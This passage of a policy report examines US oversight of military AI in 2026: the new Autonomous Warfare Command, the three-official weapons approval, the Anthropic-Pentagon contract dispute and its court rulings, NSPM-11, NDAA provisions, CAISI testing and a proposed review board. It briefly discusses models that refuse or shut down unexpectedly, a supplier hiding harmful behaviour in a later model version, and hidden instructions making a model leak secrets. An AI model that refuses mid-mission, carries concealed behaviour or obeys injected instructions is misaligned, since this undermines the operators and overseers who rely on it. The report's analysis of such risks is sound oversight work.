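Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the tests did not reveal the fault at all. The chance that the weapon gets through becomes

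0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064 ≈ 34%.

Even a hundred officials could not reduce this below 30%, so better testing would help more than another official's approval. But the administration's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. He wanted to "fuse procurement with operations", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A four-star officer will lead the command, and each service will set up its own branch of it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

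A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. In a memo of 30 November, they planned to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October. They also planned to discuss new buying powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass a law, they wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

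The command will promote uncrewed weapons, since its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" them. Joining buyers and users helps because soldiers who find that a drone loses its target in smoke can tell the engineers the same day. But the soldiers may never learn of harm to civilians far from the launch site.

The announced plans do not remove the senior review. The 2023 directive already requires Special Operations Command, which both buys equipment and runs operations, to submit its autonomous weapons for approval. The Pentagon could treat the new command the same way.

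The pressure on the reviewers would still grow. A policy chief who refused a weapon would delay one of the Secretary's priorities, and the command's leader might have direct access to the Secretary, as Project Agincourt's leaders do now. If the command changed its drones' software every week, someone would also have to decide each time whether the change was large enough to require a new review, and the engineers who made the change would usually judge first.

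### The case for shared approval

The main argument for this arrangement is that the people who approve a weapon should understand war and answer for the result. The three officials can see secret intelligence, consult experts from across the department and order changes to training or tactics as well as to the weapon. An outside regulator would need years to build similar knowledge. The officials also have different concerns, so they can reject a weapon that impresses engineers if it would alarm allies or confuse troops.

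Trump's memorandum relies on the same principle. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the chain of command accountable for military AI, with no external regulator. In the Pentagon's defense, the directive arguably gives insiders real power to stop a weapon, which CDAO's responsible AI staff lack.

Critics doubt that insiders will use that power. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits on military use as a sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That dispute does not show how officials judge a particular weapon, but because the reviews are secret, the Pentagon has no public record with which to answer critics.

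Shared approval can also blur responsibility, as it did for the airworthiness of Britain's Nimrod aircraft. Each of the three Pentagon officials who sign could similarly assume that another has studied the tests. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring each official to record which evidence they checked and why they found it sufficient.

| Question | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
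|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | There is no safety head; the president appoints the officials who sign |
| Who sets the budget? | The review has no budget of its own; each member's office pays for its part in the working group |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | Developers and the services' testers, with help from the working group |
| Can the body stop a weapon, or only advise? | Any one of the three officials can stop a weapon that needs review |
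| Who sees its findings? | Senior Pentagon officials; the directive requires no public report |
| Who can waive its rules? | The Deputy Secretary, in cases of urgent military need |

The approval process for autonomous weapons gives officials more power to stop a weapon than the Pentagon's other AI rules do. If the testing director had a vote, someone whom the law makes independent of weapons buyers would have that power. Hegseth could add this vote by revising the directive, but he or a successor could remove it the same way.

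## Limits set by Congress and by AI companies

A Secretary of Defense can rewrite the Pentagon's own AI rules, but not an act of Congress or a company's terms of sale. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep two limits on military use in its contracts, and the government tried to bar it from defence work. Congress has far more power than a supplier, but most of its laws on military AI require reports or let the Pentagon write the rules.

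### The two uses Anthropic refused

Most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

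Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyber attacks, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required similar wording in all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

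Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, and a model could turn them into a profile of each person. A better model might remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

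The two limits left the Pentagon a great deal of freedom. Like Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, they did not cover most software that recommends targets. American forces used Claude with Maven to rank targets in Iran, and Anthropic's terms apparently allowed this because people made the final decisions.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised those concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

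If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, although the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The government then took several steps within about a week:

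- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out.
- Hegseth barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects.
- Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- The Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove its products within 180 days.

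Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Michael had negotiated with Anthropic, and his job includes speeding up AI adoption, so he was a poor choice to judge whether the company was dangerous. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before such a designation, and the government later conceded that it had made procedural errors.

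### Two courts reach different conclusions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures later that month and struck most of them down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot change it or switch it off. Each new version replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test it before use.

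By then the government had stopped relying on the claim about interference during operations. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a later version. This is harder to rule out, because testing can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, and testers try 3,000 requests. The chance that they see no refusal is

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 74%.

But the same is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it trusted the company.

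By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

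On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

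For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, though Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against doing any business with Anthropic. The ruling gives the two limits little protection, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. The Pentagon can lawfully drop a company whose terms it dislikes, as long as it does not punish the company for speaking out.

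### Elected authority and the maker's knowledge

Trump and Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not unelected technology executives, should decide how the military fights. This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company can change its terms without a public debate. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, officers might not know which program they could use in an emergency. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to ask for an exception. If so, a company executive might have had to decide whether to grant one during an attack.

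Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He said the limits came from knowing how Claude behaves and where it fails. A warning that a model cannot reliably choose targets is similar to an aircraft maker setting a maximum take-off weight, which does not give the maker command of the air force.

That defence is weaker for the surveillance limit, which also rests on a judgement about democratic values. Congress has a better claim than Anthropic or the Pentagon to decide how far the government may watch its citizens. But a promise to use AI lawfully protects people only if the law covers what AI can now do. Such a promise also does little about unreliable software.

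### What suppliers must now accept

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which national security staff depend. It also bars companies from making material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

This rule could improve safety, because troops are more likely to be using the version that testers approved if a supplier cannot quietly change the model. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault could not withdraw the model or install a major fix on its own. An official would have to approve the change quickly, and the memorandum doesn't name that official.

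It is also unclear whether the rule forbids limits that exist only in a contract. Anthropic could tell the Pentagon not to use Claude for a particular purpose, but it could not block that use. A lawyer could argue that such a company does not have the power to "prevent use". The Pentagon could reply that a right to sue or cancel the licence has the same effect.

The memorandum's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also covers subcontractors. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed.

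The memorandum also called for faster adoption of models from several suppliers, and criticised earlier governments for depending on one. The Pentagon had already started adding suppliers. Anthropic was once the only supplier of advanced models on its most secret networks, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had cleared eight suppliers. Having several protects the armed forces if one fails or raises its prices, but also makes any one supplier's limits easier to get around.

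Suppose each supplier has a 30% chance of accepting a use that others might refuse, and they decide independently. With one supplier, the Pentagon has a 30% chance of getting what it wants. With eight, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%.

Under Directive 3000.09, any one of three officials can stop an autonomous weapon that needs review, but suppliers can stop a use of AI only if all eight refuse to sell. The true chance of finding a willing supplier may be even higher because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. That fear might also make a supplier hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its model is unfit for a particular job.

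### Whether a seller can be independent

Anthropic also promotes military AI, since it makes money when the armed forces use more of it. Its safety staff work for the same company that wants to sell it. A company can also profit from a reputation for caution, so a public refusal may partly serve its commercial interests.

But Anthropic's limits are in one respect more credible than most of the Pentagon's rules, because the company kept them when they became very expensive. It told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its willingness to risk that loss over the two uses it refused doesn't show that it would be equally strict about faults in a product it wanted to sell.

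A rival supplier may be less strict. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In an internal memo that *The Information* published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, so his word is not enough, and outsiders would need to see the contract and the test results to know whether he was right.

Suppliers are most useful for their knowledge of how they trained a model and where it tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows how its forces use it. The Pentagon could require suppliers to disclose known faults, punish those that hide them and protect those that report them. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that this would work better than relying on companies to act conscientiously.

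### What Congress has already put into law

Congress sets most military policy in a yearly defence authorisation act. The AI provisions in these acts so far differ in how much they let the Pentagon decide.

| Defence act | What Congress did | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Required notice within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 | Congress, if it acts on the notice |
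| Fiscal 2025 | Required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Congress, if it acts on the reports |
| Fiscal 2025 | Declared that AI should not weaken human control of nuclear weapons | The Pentagon, which writes the detailed rules |
| Fiscal 2026 | Required notice of waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Congress, if it acts on the notice |
| Fiscal 2026 | Told the Pentagon to set up a team from several offices to assess AI models | A new reviewer inside the Pentagon |
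| Fiscal 2026 | Required the Secretary to request enough money for the independent testing office | An existing reviewer with legal protection |

Members of Congress may learn from the reports how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved, even though the department keeps individual reviews from the public. The reports can help Congress intervene, but they don't stop a weapon. A notice sent after a waiver may also come too late to affect a weapon's first use.

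The assessment team could improve testing by giving different offices a common way to judge models. But the Secretary appoints its members' superiors and controls their work. The team lacks the testing office's legal independence.

The fiscal 2025 act made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In practice, a person must act before a weapon launches. The provision does not create an inspector or set a penalty, and it does not stop AI from influencing the president's decision. If a program wrongly reports incoming missiles, a president may have only minutes to question the report. An order to launch based on that report would still comply with the policy, because a person would carry it out.

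The provision, which only Congress can repeal, has nonetheless lasted longer than a presidential rule. Guidance issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI forbade agencies to remove people from critical steps in a decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. He may have put a similar rule in the new memorandum's classified annex, but the public cannot check.

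Congress could have gone further by passing a 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Tying the limit to funding would have given it more force, though someone would still have had to decide which systems violated it.

### The fiscal 2027 defence act

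By 15 October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A November spending summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. Liang reported that the Senate committee's version includes rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but negotiations can change or remove provisions in one chamber's bill, as happened to some of the Senate's nuclear reforms in 1974.

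Lawmakers have reason to want firmer terms. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Yet Congress also wants faster adoption of new weapons, and a detailed limit can become outdated before the next yearly act. Congress could avoid some of this problem by specifying who must approve a system and leaving the test methods to experts. Requiring the Secretary to "develop guidance" would instead return the decision to the department whose conduct worried Congress.

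### What the Commerce Department can test

The government already has AI testers outside the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. It looks especially for national security risks, such as a model's ability to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. In 2024 it formed a task force on such testing that included CDAO and the National Security Agency (NSA).

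CAISI could examine a new model once and share the results with every military service. If the Army wanted to build a planning tool on a commercial model, for example, CAISI could test whether instructions hidden in a document can make the model leak secrets. The Army would still have to test whether tired officers using the finished tool would notice a bad recommendation, because CAISI would know much less about that.

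CAISI also has no power to block a military system, and NSPM-11 gives it no part in writing the standard testing methods. Excluding CAISI from that work keeps secret information among people with the right clearances, but it leaves out testers with close links to the companies. Those links have a drawback too, because CAISI depends on companies' cooperation and belongs to a department that promotes American business.

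### A separate reviewer for military AI

In 2024, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, two civil liberties lawyers, suggested the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for overseeing national security AI. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes to see whether they respect people's rights. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They can read secret documents and publish their findings, but their recommendations are not binding.

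A similar board for AI would need engineers as well as lawyers, and access to test results, records of failures and the systems themselves. Congress would also have to decide whether the board could block the use of a system or only advise. If an advisory board reported that a targeting program confused ambulances with troop carriers, the Secretary could still keep using it. A board with a veto could prevent that, but it could also keep a useful defence from troops under attack. Congress could limit the veto to a few dangerous uses and allow short emergency waivers, with immediate notice to lawmakers.

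Cost is a weak objection. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose security-cleared inspectors work inside secret sites, received $42 million in fiscal 2026. The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would provide nearly $1.1 trillion. A board of the same size would cost about four cents for every $1,000 in that bill.

Finding experts would be harder, because suppliers and the Pentagon want the same people. NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national security problems, which might provide some of them. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would work. Members who still worked for suppliers might have to judge their own employer's products or a rival's.

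The Pentagon's objection about interference with commanders would also apply to a board, but less so if the board's mandate were limited to approving systems before battle. Others would worry that giving more people access to secrets makes leaks more likely, but security clearances have helped the nuclear safety board manage that risk.

Such a board could also lose its members. Trump removed the privacy board's three Democrats in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum, and the nuclear safety board has only one member left. Congress could let career staff keep inspecting and publishing when seats are empty, but it could not force a president to nominate anyone.

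| Question | An AI supplier | Congress | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The company | Voters elect members; there is no single safety head | Commerce Department leaders |
| Who sets the budget? | The company, partly from military sales | Congress | Congress, through the Commerce Department |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | The supplier knows the model but may not see how the military uses it | A small staff, with help from auditors and the testing office | Experts on AI models, with less knowledge of weapons |
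| Can the body stop a system, or only advise? | It can refuse to sell, but the Pentagon can buy elsewhere | It can forbid a use or withhold money | It can only advise |
| Who sees its findings? | The company decides, unless a law or contract requires disclosure | The public sees the laws; many reports are secret | Companies and agencies, with some public reports |
| Who can waive its rules? | The company, in its contracts | Congress, or an official whom a law allows to grant waivers | It has no binding rules for the military |

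Of the three, only Congress can forbid every supplier and every military service to use AI for a particular purpose. But it learns about secret systems mainly from the Pentagon, so if the Pentagon leaves a fault out of its reports, Congress may keep funding the system without knowing to ask about the fault.
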